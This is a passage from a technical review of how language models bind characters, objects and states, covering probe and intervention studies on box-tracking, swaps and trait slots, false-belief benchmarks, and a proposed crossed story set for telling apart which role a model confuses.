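Removing RoPE from the layers without the short window made the model less positional, but the short window alone did not. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the model then has more difficulty numbering the items, because the layers with explicit position attend to only a small part of the text, and the layers that attend to all of it have no explicit position. They predict that a wider window would reduce the effect, but have not tested this.

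The last three rows come from longer texts with facts hidden in them. The model with the least positional information was much better at collecting all the relevant values but worse at choosing one of several similar keys. This matters for crossed stories, where questions about Anna's cup and Anna's box share a word. But the choice of mechanism can't explain all of the difference, because the middle model also did worse than the first at choosing a key, even though it was no less positional.

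Training data may also affect how much a model relies on position. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text mostly used position in lists of up to eight objects, while a model also trained on images mostly matched the content of the words.

### Belief tracking in longer stories

The restaurant experiments tested ordering IDs with two or three triples, where order is most reliable. In the swap at the last token, the model answered "beer" even though both questions named Carla and the cup, so it followed the order rather than the words.

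The same swap would probably give less consistent results in a story with 20 characters. For a triple in the middle of the story, the model might answer with a neighbouring character's drink, or with the drink that matches the names in the question. It could still answer ordinary questions correctly by using the names, so good accuracy on long stories would not show that it uses ordering IDs.

Accuracy might fall more on questions with the answer "unknown" if the model answers them by comparing the character's number with the object's. If it can't easily distinguish 10 from 11, it could treat the tenth character as having filled the eleventh container and report a drink that the character knows nothing about. Nobody has run these tests on belief stories, so this is only a prediction from the results on lists.

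Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two of the model families in the belief experiments, are among those with more positional encodings in Enouen and Galhotra's results. Models with mixed encodings, such as Gemma 4, may depend less on ordering IDs even in short stories.

### One known word is enough

Most of the tasks use groups of three entities, but one entity from the question is always enough to find the right group, because all the entities in a list are different. In "What music did Mary play on the guitar?", the model could ignore either "Mary" or "guitar" and still find the right answer. Questions about a person and a relation such as "lives in" need both.

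For the same reason, the formula has only one lexical term and one reflexive term. Both words in the question always lead to the same group, so the results can't show how much each contributes or whether the model combines them.

In a crossed list, neither mechanism could find the answer from one word. If Mary plays pop on the guitar and rock on the piano, while John plays rock on the guitar and pop on the piano, "Mary" and "guitar" each lead to both pop and rock. For the question "Who played pop on the guitar?", the reflexive pointers at "pop" and "guitar" each lead to both Mary and John.

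## States that change and tokens that hold several bindings

False-belief stories like Maxi's depend on a change that one character misses. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes 192 passages in which an object is moved while the character who put it away either watches or is absent. The object ends up in the same place either way, but the character's belief changes only if they see the move.

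A model therefore has to register the change and keep the old state for any character who missed the change. Most research on how models register changes uses texts without characters, so it covers only the first half of the task.

### The box task

The texts in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* list the contents of seven numbered boxes and then describe up to twelve operations on them.

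| Operation | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| PUT | Put the watch into Box 1 | adds a new object |
| REMOVE | Remove the jar from Box 2 | takes an object out |
| MOVE | Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | takes an object out of one box and adds it to another |

If Box 1 held a peach at the start, the model should complete "Box 1 contains the" with the peach, the watch and the apple.

With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave a box's exact contents in 91.3% of cases after one operation on that box, but only 57.3% after seven. Without worked examples, CodeLlama-13B, the model studied most closely, got just 5.1% right after one operation, partly because it rarely identified empty boxes as empty. The first object it named was correct more often, in 91% of cases after a single PUT and 84% after a single REMOVE. The experiments on single operations mostly use cases where the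 first object was correct, so they describe how the model picks that object rather than how it produces a full list.

### Updating while reading or working it out when asked

A model could keep track of what is in every box as it reads, or it could wait until the question names a box and then work out only that box's contents from the earlier text.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in, if any. Another predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy in CodeLlama, where chance is about 12%. The second set reached nearly 90%, where chance is about 50%. The last token thus encodes the contents of the named box, but little about the others.

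This alone would not rule out updating, because the model could spread the updated contents over many tokens. The researchers therefore also trained probes at the box numbers inside the operations to predict what each box held at that point. In CodeLlama, these probes found 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were there. For probes at the last token, the figures were 63% and 57%.

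The researchers conclude that CodeLlama and Llama-3.1-70B combine all the relevant operations in parallel, rather than replaying the changes in order, from layer to layer, after the question is asked. If the models replayed the changes, the contents before an operation should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. In both models, the earlier contents were readable in about the same layers as the final ones, but less accurately.

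This matters for false beliefs. A model that replayed the changes would pass through the state Maxi last saw, and could use it to answer a question about his belief. If the model instead combines all the changes at once, it has no intermediate state to use and would have to get Maxi's belief from an earlier part of the text.

### Tags at objects and boxes

The PUT operation, which adds an object to a box, works much like ordinary binding. CodeLlama uses the same directions in the residual stream to pass on an object's order, whether the object started in the box or was added later. The attention heads that first link the object to its box are mostly different in the two cases, but they do a similar job.

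REMOVE is harder to study because a successful removal leaves nothing for the model to output. The researchers compared the scores of possible answers with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2." Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the jar's score less, so the jar fell in the ranking. The jar also fell when the question was about a different box. Most of the other models they checked showed the same pattern.

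The researchers then looked for a record of the removal. They trained a probe for each of the 700 object-box pairs to tell whether the object had never been in the box, was there now, or had been removed. The probes could tell these states apart at both the object and the box number in the operation, and did better at the box number. To find out which record the model uses, the researchers erased the probes' directions from the vector at one token and let the model answer.

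| Tag erased | At the object | At the box number |
|---|---|---|
| "removed", after REMOVE | the model names the removed object again | no effect on the removed object |
| "exists", after PUT | the model omits the added object, but often gets the others wrong too | the model omits the added object and keeps the others |

The successful cases came from a few early layers. Erasing the "removed" tag at the box number also failed when the researchers did it across many layers at once or pushed the vector towards "exists".

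The researchers compare the tag to the triple in a binding lookback, with the object, the box and the object's status as the three items. In these terms, a triple can be read at the box number's token, but the model relies on the tag at the object's token, which does not identify the box the removal applies to.

### Why a move is harder to read out

When CodeLlama reaches "apple" in "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", it has not yet processed either box number. The correct label is "removed" for the apple and Box 0, and "exists" for the apple and Box 1. A probe at "apple" can detect that a move is under way, but it cannot determine which label goes with which box. PUT and REMOVE don't have this problem because the verb alone determines the label.

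The size of the effect fits this explanation. A third of the operations are moves, and guessing between two labels is wrong half of the time, so the error rate should be at least

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

This allows an accuracy of about 83%, and Llama-3.1-70B's probes at the object peaked at about 84%. Without the moves, CodeLlama's probes at the object were almost perfect. The label is no longer in doubt at the box number, but the signal there weakens as the list of operations gets longer.

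The order of the words causes the difficulty, and the model need not represent moves specially. Erasing tags affected moves and the other two operations similarly, so the researchers describe a move as a "removed" tag at the object plus an "exists" tag at the new box. It is unclear how these two tags work together. If the "removed" tag suppresses "apple" as an answer for every box, it should also suppress it for Box 1, where the apple now is, unless the "exists" tag is strong enough to compensate.

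The story of Maxi also depends on a move. In "his mother moves the chocolate to the green box", the vector at "chocolate" could contain the old location, but it cannot contain the new one because "green" comes later.

### When removal affects the wrong box

In the original box task, each object is in only one box at a time, so the object is enough to identify its box. A model can therefore suppress a removed object everywhere and still answer correctly. The researchers wrote three new kinds of text, 300 of each, in which this shortcut fails. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the "removed" tag in the best single layer brought it back.

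| Text | CodeLlama-13B: omitted | restored | Llama-3.1-70B: omitted | restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, although it is in Box 3; ask about Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Pills in Boxes 0 and 3; remove the pill from Box 0; ask about Box 3 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0; ask about Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The last figure for Llama is based on only a handful of failures. CodeLlama's low restoration rate in the third row makes sense, because the model also has to detect that the PUT came after the REMOVE, and erasing a tag does not help with that.

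The second row shows role confusion. Leaving out the pill is right for Box 0 but wrong for Box 3. The model registered the removal of a pill but did not restrict it to the right box.

A false belief needs a similar restriction, because a tag that only marks the chocolate as removed could not represent Maxi's belief that it is still in the blue box. However, the answer to a question about Maxi is a place, so suppressing the word "chocolate" would not cause an error. The model would make the same mistake in his story only if it suppressed the old location, "blue box", for everyone. The box experiments don't test whether it does.

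### Swapping two boxes

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) also supports the view that models work out changes when asked. In its texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence swaps the contents of S and R, and the question is what R now contains.

The model could record that R now contains the sock and S the rabbit. Oh and Demberg argue that it instead leaves the original bindings alone and redirects the search:

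$$\text{Box R} \;\longrightarrow\; 0 \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{swap}\;}\; 1 \;\longrightarrow\; \text{sock}.$$

Here 0 and 1 are the binding IDs that the boxes and their contents received at the start.

They copied vectors from a run with a different arrangement, either at the full stop after the swap sentence or at the colon where the model answers. Copying at the full stop had an effect for only one of the three boxes, while copying at the colon had a stronger effect for all three. By the colon, the model has read the question and may already have worked out the answer, so the strong effect there is not surprising. The weak effect at the full stop is more informative. If that token held a complete updated record, copying it should have changed the answer for every box that differed between the runs. The update could still be stored elsewhere in the sentence, for example at the letters of the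 boxes.

Oh and Demberg also tested whether attention heads match binding IDs, by changing the IDs in the queries and keys of a small group of heads. In Gemma-2-9B, these heads switched their main attention to the other ID in 47% of cases when the query changed and in 31% when the keys changed. If the heads match IDs, changing both together should cancel the effect. Doing so reduced the figure to 12%, close to the 6% for a random change. In two Llama models, changing the query had little effect and the changes did not cancel, so the evidence for matching is weaker there.

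If a model leaves the original bindings intact, it can answer for a character who missed the swap by simply skipping the redirection. The model would then need to decide for each character whether to apply the change, and could base that decision on who was present in the story. Oh and Demberg used texts without characters, so they did not test this possibility.

### What the sentence about a change contains

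A model that works out changes when asked may still compute something about them as it reads. Wu and Shomali (2026) looked for traces of this computation in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*. They had a model read the whole text, then hid everything except the sentence about the change and asked a question.

For boxes, the visible sentence was something like "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", which doesn't name the contents. Three models answered at most 6% of these questions correctly. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed only how the model read its stored vectors when answering. Accuracy rose to 75–100%, though the vectors were unchanged. The sentence's stored vectors must therefore contain information about the contents that the model hardly uses without the add-on.

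The result for stories is the most relevant to false belief. The visible sentence gave only the new location, as in "Jack moved the apple to the green_box", and the question asked where the apple was at the beginning. Llama-3.1-8B answered 4% of these questions correctly before training and at least 97% after it, so the old location can be recovered from the sentence about the move. Wu and Shomali caution that the add-on may compute the answer from traces in the vectors rather than read a finished record. They also did not test questions about what someone believed.

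In a separate task with lines of code such as `a = b + 1`, they found that the token "b" in this line contains the variable's name, position and value. The untrained model mainly uses this token to find the line that defines "b". All three pieces of information describe the same variable. The name and position are two ways of finding it, unlike a character and an object, which are different participants.

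### Current and previous characters at one token

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether one token can carry information about two characters. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in turn, in four sentences each. The sentences imply one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition, without naming it. They recorded the vectors at the full stops in a middle layer of Qwen3-32B and trained a probe to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

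The probe has several classifiers, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots, and learns which of them to use for each character at each token. If $h_t$ is the vector at token $t$, the prediction for character $e$ is

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} h_t\Big),$$

where $W_k$ is the classifier for slot $k$ and $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ is its weight for that character at that token. With a single slot, the probe has to predict the same trait for everyone at a given token. Its accuracy over all characters and tokens was 29.7%. A second slot raised this to 47.0%, and four slots to 56.3%.

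One slot came to specialise in the character being described, and the probe predicted that character's trait almost perfectly. Another specialised in the character described just before. The model encodes a trait in different directions in these two slots, whose weights had a correlation of only 0.11. Earlier characters' traits were much harder to read, except the first character's. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar gain from a second slot.

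These slots differ from the value slot of Steele and colleagues, which holds a colour whether it is believed or real. Here, the direction for a trait depends on whether it belongs to the most recent character or the one before. When a user and an assistant took turns describing characters, the same two slots appeared in both speakers' turns, so the code for the previous character does not identify a particular person.

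### What each slot is used for

To test whether the model uses this information, Bogdan and Lindsey wrote short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They changed the information about Alice either at the words about her, where she is the current character, or at the words about Bob, where she is the previous one.

| Question | Change at Alice's words | Change at Bob's words |
|---|---|---|
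| Who came after Alice? | changes the answer | changes the answer |
| Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits? | no clear effect | changes the answer |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | changes the answer | almost no effect |
| Who is tall? | changes the answer | almost no effect |

For the second question, the researchers added a direction to the vectors instead of copying vectors from another run. When they changed the vectors at the word "cool" to make the previous character seem "uncool", the model was more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite change made it less likely to. At Alice's words, changes in both directions made the model report more conflicts, which suggests that they merely disrupted it.

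The model uses the previous-character slot to compare neighbouring characters or recall their order, but not to answer questions about a single character. For example, a probe can decode that Alice is tall from the activations at Bob's words, but the model retrieves this from the activations at Alice's words. The model may not need the copy at Bob's words, because Alice's words were always available in these tests.

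### Two bindings that share a token

Some sentences require one word to be linked to two characters in different roles. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and had them complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares". The word "food" has to be linked both to Alice, who prepares it, and to Bob, who consumes it.

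This text has the same structure as the crossed story about Anna and Ben, with people, verbs and objects as the three roles, so separate pairs are not enough to identify the right answer.

| Model | Result on the shared word |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | barely above the 50% expected from guessing |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 | frequent errors |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | most consistently right |

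Some older closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, also struggled. A model could score 75% by correctly linking one person to each object and guessing the rest, so scores up to 75% do not show success.

Most models were nearly perfect when the text stated the four facts separately, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one fact at each name. So they can answer questions about crossed triples when each triple has its own token. But with facts this short, they might be answering by finding similar wording in the text.

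A simple calculation shows why a shared token could cause trouble. Suppose the model adds a vector for each person and each verb at the object, with $c_A$ and $c_B$ for Alice and Bob, and $v_P$ and $v_C$ for preparing and consuming. Then

$$\text{food:}\ (c_A + v_P) + (c_B + v_C), \qquad \text{drinks:}\ (c_B + v_P) + (c_A + v_C).$$

The two sums are identical, so the model could do no better than chance. Additive addresses work well when each token stores one fact, but when a token stores two, the sum doesn't preserve which parts belong together. Qwen3-32B's result is what one would expect from additive addresses, although the experiment doesn't show that they cause it.

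A model could avoid the problem by storing each combination as a unit, for example as a product of the two vectors:

$$M_{\text{food}} = c_A v_P^{\top} + c_B v_C^{\top}, \qquad M_{\text{drinks}} = c_B v_P^{\top} + c_A v_C^{\top}.$$

If the vectors have length one and vectors for different people or verbs are at right angles, the question about Alice preparing something gives $c_A^{\top} M v_P = 1$ for food and 0 for drinks. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that frontier models may use combined codes of this kind, keep the two facts in separate slots, or place one of them at the next token, such as the full stop, but they could not look inside these models to check. They also tested only immediate answers, and a model that reasons in writing first could restate each fact in its own sentence.

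### Two characters' views of one object

In the lookback account, the token for a state carries the ordering IDs of a character and an object. Whether that token would ever have to represent two characters' views depends on what they believe and how the story is worded.

If Anna and Ben both believe that the cup is blue, the word "blue" can carry the IDs of both. Simply adding the IDs works, because the resulting address "Anna, Ben, cup" matches a question about either of them. If Anna believes that the cup is blue and Ben believes that it is red, the story will usually contain both colour words, and each can have its own address, so no single token has to hold both beliefs.

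A sum fails when one colour word applies to two characters and two objects, as in "Anna thinks the cup, and Ben thinks the box, is blue." The address would then match Anna's belief about the box just as well as her belief about the cup.

It would also fail if the model stored the colours at the word "cup", because Anna with blue and Ben with red add up to the same vector as Anna with red and Ben with blue. Two slots could keep these views separate, and Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that slots might hold both what is true and what a user believes. But their characters had traits, not beliefs, and Qwen3-32B did not use the previous-character slot when asked about one particular person. If it stored Anna's view only in that slot, it might detect that she and Ben disagree but be unable to say what colour she thinks the cup is.

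## Which role goes wrong, and a story set that would show it

A wrong answer about Anna's cup can show what the model confused if each possible mistake leads to a different colour. Suppose Anna sees the cup when it is white, and again after someone paints it blue. She also sees a yellow box. After she leaves, someone paints the cup green, and Ben sees it. Then someone paints it red when nobody else is there. What colour does Anna believe the cup is?

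| Answer | What the answer describes | What the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| blue | Anna's belief about the cup | nothing |
| green | Ben's belief about the cup | the character |
| yellow | Anna's belief about the box | the object |
| white | the cup when Anna first saw it | the moment |
| red | the cup as it really is | belief or reality |
| "unknown" | no belief at all | whether Anna has a belief |

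Green, yellow and white are role confusions, because each would be the right answer for another character, object or moment. If a model treats reality like another character, red is the same kind of mistake as green. Steele and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models form representations of what is really true in their earliest layers, and of the character's belief only in the middle ones. A model whose later step fails might therefore default to red. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a wrong "unknown" a conservative error.

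The story of Maxi can't separate these mistakes. If a model answers that Maxi will look where his mother put the chocolate, it could be giving the chocolate's real location, its latest location or his mother's belief, because all three are the same place. The story also has only one object, so the model can't confuse it with another.

### What partial matches predict

If each colour word carries an address made of a character and an object, some mistakes should be more common than others. The following illustrative calculation does not come from any of the studies. It assumes a story in which every character has seen every object, and each pair of character and object has a different colour.

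As in the earlier calculation for Anna and Ben, each matching part adds 3 to a colour's attention score, so a colour with $k$ matching parts has the weight $e^{3k}$. With $n$ characters and $m$ objects, the right colour's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + n - 1} \times \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + m - 1}.$$

| | 2 characters, 2 objects | 5 characters, 5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Right colour | 90.7% | 69.5% |
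| Each colour that matches on one part | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| All such colours together | 9.0% | 27.7% |
| Each colour that matches on neither | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All such colours together | 0.2% | 2.8% |

In the larger story, a third of the wrong colours share a character or an object with the question, but that third receives 91% of the weight on wrong colours. The 3 in the exponent is arbitrary. With 1 instead, the share would be 58%, still well above a third.

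A model that always gave the colour with the largest weight would make no mistakes in either story, so these weights are not error rates. If something else, such as a preference for a recent word, leads the model to give a different colour, that colour should usually match on one part.

The formula multiplies one term for the character by one for the object, so if answers followed the weights, a model would confuse the character equally often whether or not it also confused the object. A model that tended to confuse both at once, for example by drawing on the wrong sentence, would not fit this pattern.

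Retrieval by position predicts such jumps because it confuses neighbouring groups in a list. If the 25 facts in the larger story came in random order, the neighbour of the right fact would share its character or object only a third of the time. The order has to be random because in a story that covers everything Anna saw before turning to Ben, most neighbours would share the character, and confusing them would look like a mistake about the object.

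### Tests with only two answers

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* gives the broadest recent results on false belief, covering 41 models from five families. In one of its 12 scenarios, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. David either watches her or is out buying snacks. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence about where he thinks the wine is or where he goes to get it. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge".

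The models were right 56.4% of the time on average, and the best reached 74.5%. People who read the same passages were right 82.7% of the time. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether David had seen the move. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

The test can't show which role the models confused. When David is away, the wrong answer is "fridge", which is where the wine really is, where it was last and where Marta believes it is. When David watches, the wrong answer is "garage", an old location where nobody believes the wine still is. No passage has a question about a second object, and "unknown" is not one of the answers.

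The same passages show how a total score can hide opposite mistakes. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on them. The word "thinks" made the models more accurate when David's belief was false and less accurate when it was true. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The researchers suggest that people often write "X thinks" when X is wrong, so models learn to expect a contrast with the facts. A model that answered "garage" whenever it read "David thinks" would get every such question right when his belief was false and wrong when it was true, for a total of 50%, the same as guessing.

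A third study of these passages, *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026), comes closer to isolating confusion between characters. The study followed models from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families through training. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models rose above chance. The table gives the accuracy of the largest, OLMo 2 13B, averaged over the points in training tested.

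| David's belief | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| False | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| True | 50.3% | 78.1% |

The average of these four figures is 56%, which describes none of them well.

Rivière and colleagues then asked about Marta instead of David. She moved the wine herself, so the answer is always "fridge". With "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B leaned towards "garage". It also gave "garage" more probability when David had a false belief, although the question was not about him. They estimated that the word "thinks" multiplied the odds of "garage" by about nine, and that David's false belief multiplied them by about two and a half.

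The second effect suggests that David's belief interferes with the answer about Marta, but it isn't proof, because the passages also differ in wording. A story in which someone leaves the room may make the model more likely to give a false-belief answer, whoever the question is about. If David believed that the wine was in a third place, an answer naming that place would be much clearer evidence of interference.

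The model also made mistakes on plain questions about who did what. It usually answered correctly when asked where the wine was at the start and at the end, and who moved it to the fridge. But when asked who put it in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David. It therefore tracked the wine's locations better than the link between David and the garage.

### Tracking events and tracking beliefs

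Some errors on belief questions may be failures to track events rather than beliefs. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated stories with a program that records what every character knows after each event. The program picked out questions whose answer depends on the character, such as whether Anne knows that the apple has been salted when Beth does not. The other questions have the same answer for every character, so the model only has to track events.

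| Model | Answer depends on the character | Same answer for every character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45% | 26% |

Confusing one character with another can't cause an error on the second kind of question, because the answer would still be right. Those errors must come from a failure to track the object, the moment or something else. Sclar and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so the results don't show which.

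These percentages are not typical of the models, because the program searched for stories that the tested model would get wrong. It may have found those where events were hardest to follow. Some questions had yes-or-no answers and others asked for a place, so guessing correctly may have been easier in one column than in the other.

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, found the opposite. In one of their stories, Bob meets Alice in one room and sees her leave for a second room, but doesn't know that she later goes to a third. If the question is "Where does Bob think Alice is?", the first room is an outdated answer, the second is the right answer, and the third is where Alice really is. For a longer version with a belief about a belief, they compared the belief question with one about events, such as where Alice went when the three characters were in the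 same room. Every model did better on the question about events.

The two studies measure different things. Getachew and Saparov's question about events describes the moment the model has to find, so the model doesn't have to work out which one matters. They also generated their stories by placing random events around a fixed plot, not by searching for failures.

When GPT-4 answered wrongly, it most often replied that there was not enough information, although the prompt stated that there was. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, most often failed by running out of space. Apart from these failures, the most common mistake was to name the room where the two characters first met, which is an outdated state. The accuracy results showed no clear bias towards Alice's latest location. But the error counts group that location with other wrong rooms, so they don't show how often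 a model gave the true state instead of the believed one.

Errors can also be classified by reading the model's written reasoning. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for wrong answers in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* and found two relevant types. In a state-tracking error, the model updates Owen's belief after he has left the room. In a perspective error, it answers from the wrong point of view, which can be another person's or the model's own, so this type combines mistakes about the character with mistakes about reality.

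### Existing designs

Several tests have part of what is needed to separate the roles. *LongProc* (2025) chooses a character and an object at random from each story and asks where the character believes the object is. After each step, the model writes down where the character and the object are, whether the character sees the object, and what the character now believes. The first wrong entry could show where the error began.

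In *TactfulToM* (2025), a test about white lies, each wrong option corresponds to a particular mistake. For a question about what X thinks Y believes, one option gets Y's belief wrong, another gets X's view of it wrong, and a third gets both wrong. Wrong options for characters and objects could be designed the same way.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) has the closest design. It asks which container a given person will search for a given object, and it favours questions whose answer depends on the person. However, only 5.1% of its 14,261 questions are of this simple kind, and 76.2% are about beliefs about beliefs.

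A limited search found no belief test that fully crosses characters, objects and states. The sentences about Alice and Bob preparing and consuming food and drinks cross three roles, but one is a verb and none of the sentences describes a belief. Crossed stories are also unlikely to arise by chance. When Sclar and colleagues generated simple stories at random, 91–95% of the questions had the same answer for every character.

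### A crossed story with three colours to confuse

The following story set is a proposal, not a published test. It has to detect a model that stores only pairs and also show which role a model confused, and these aims conflict. A model that stores only pairs fails when some wrong colour goes separately with the right character and with the right object. But an answer of that colour doesn't reveal whether the model confused the character or the object. In the crossed story with two characters and two objects, a mistake about either role gives the same wrong colour, and a mistake about both gives the right one.

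A third character and a third object make room for both aims. The table gives the colour each character last saw.

| | Cup | Box | Jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | blue | red | yellow |
| Ben | red | blue | green |
| Carol | green | yellow | white |

For the question about Anna and the cup, an answer of yellow suggests a mistake about the object, and green suggests a mistake about the character. Each of these colours also occurs once elsewhere, but under the two-index account those cells match neither the character nor the object and add little. White means that the model got both roles wrong. Red appears with Anna and with the cup, but never with both at once, so a model that stores only pairs would be expected to answer red by mistake.

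The next table uses the same weights as before. In the pair model, a colour gets one match if it is paired with Anna anywhere in the story and another if it is paired with the cup.

| Answer about Anna and the cup | Two-index address | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 82.9% | 47.6% |
| red | 8.2% | 47.6% |
| yellow | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| green | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| white | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The other questions provide a comparison within the same story. Pairs are enough to answer four of the nine questions: Anna and the jar, Ben and the jar, Carol and the cup, and Carol and the box. The pair model gives the right colour 83% of the weight on these four, but only 33–48% on the other five. A two-index address gives the right colour about 83% on all nine. A language model that did equally well on both groups would be hard to explain with pairs alone.

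The story should state each sighting outright, as in "Anna last saw the cup when it was blue." Strong models already failed with three characters when they had to work out who saw what, and that difficulty would obscure the results. The order of the nine sentences should vary so that each comes equally often at the start, in the middle and at the end. The colours should also swap places between stories, in case the model prefers one.

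Other versions of the story can test the remaining mistakes. Earlier sentences can give each object an old colour, and closing sentences can give its current colour, using colours that occur nowhere else. To test ignorance, the story can leave out Carol's observation of the jar, which makes "unknown" the right answer. Four states, two green and two yellow, then match the two-index address on one index each, with equal weight. A model that answers green or yellow has answered from a match on one index when the question requires both.

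Because the word "thinks" can push a model towards a false belief, half of the questions should ask what colour the cup was when Anna last saw it. The model should also answer in its own words instead of choosing from a list. When Gong and colleagues removed the answer options from one test, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 55% to 69%, while Qwen3-8B's accuracy without written reasoning fell from 56% to 51%.

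Researchers could record the probability the model gives each colour as well as its answer. The strongest current models may make too few mistakes on nine sentences to show a pattern, but the probabilities could still show whether yellow and green are more probable than white.

### What each account predicts

The accounts differ in which questions should be hard and which wrong colours should be common.

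| Account | Hard questions | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-index address | all nine about equally | a colour that shares the character or the object |
| Separate pairs | the five that pairs can't settle | a colour that goes with both, but not together |
| Place in the list | those about the middle of the story | the colour in a neighbouring sentence |
| Event index | all nine about equally, if the numbers are distinct | a colour that shares the character or the object |

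The first and last rows are the same because a search by event also finds partial matches. Interventions on one role at a time could separate them, but changing only the character in the question is not enough. If Anna becomes Carol in the question about the cup, the two-index, pair and event accounts all predict "green".

Researchers have to make the change at a colour word in the story. Suppose they have found a subspace that seems to hold the character's part of the address. They copy the contents of that subspace from "yellow" in the sentence about Carol and the box into "blue" in the sentence about Anna and the cup, and leave the rest of the vector at "blue" unchanged. They then check which questions about Carol now have "blue" as a likely answer.

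| What the colour word stores | Carol and the cup | Carol and the box |
|---|---|---|
| Two indices | blue or green | yellow |
| Separate links to character and object | blue or green | blue or yellow |
| One number for the event | green | blue or yellow, if the copy has any effect |

If the model uses two indices, the copy links "blue" to Carol and leaves it linked to the cup. If it uses separate links, "blue" also becomes a candidate for Carol's box, because Ben's box is blue and nothing marks that link between the box and "blue" as Ben's. If it uses an event number, nothing stored at the word represents Carol alone, so the copy either moves "blue" to the whole event of Carol and the box or has no effect.

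If the model uses two indices, copying the object's part instead should make "blue" a likely answer for Anna and the box and leave the answers about Carol unchanged. If copying either part had the same effect, the supposed parts would probably not be separate indices.
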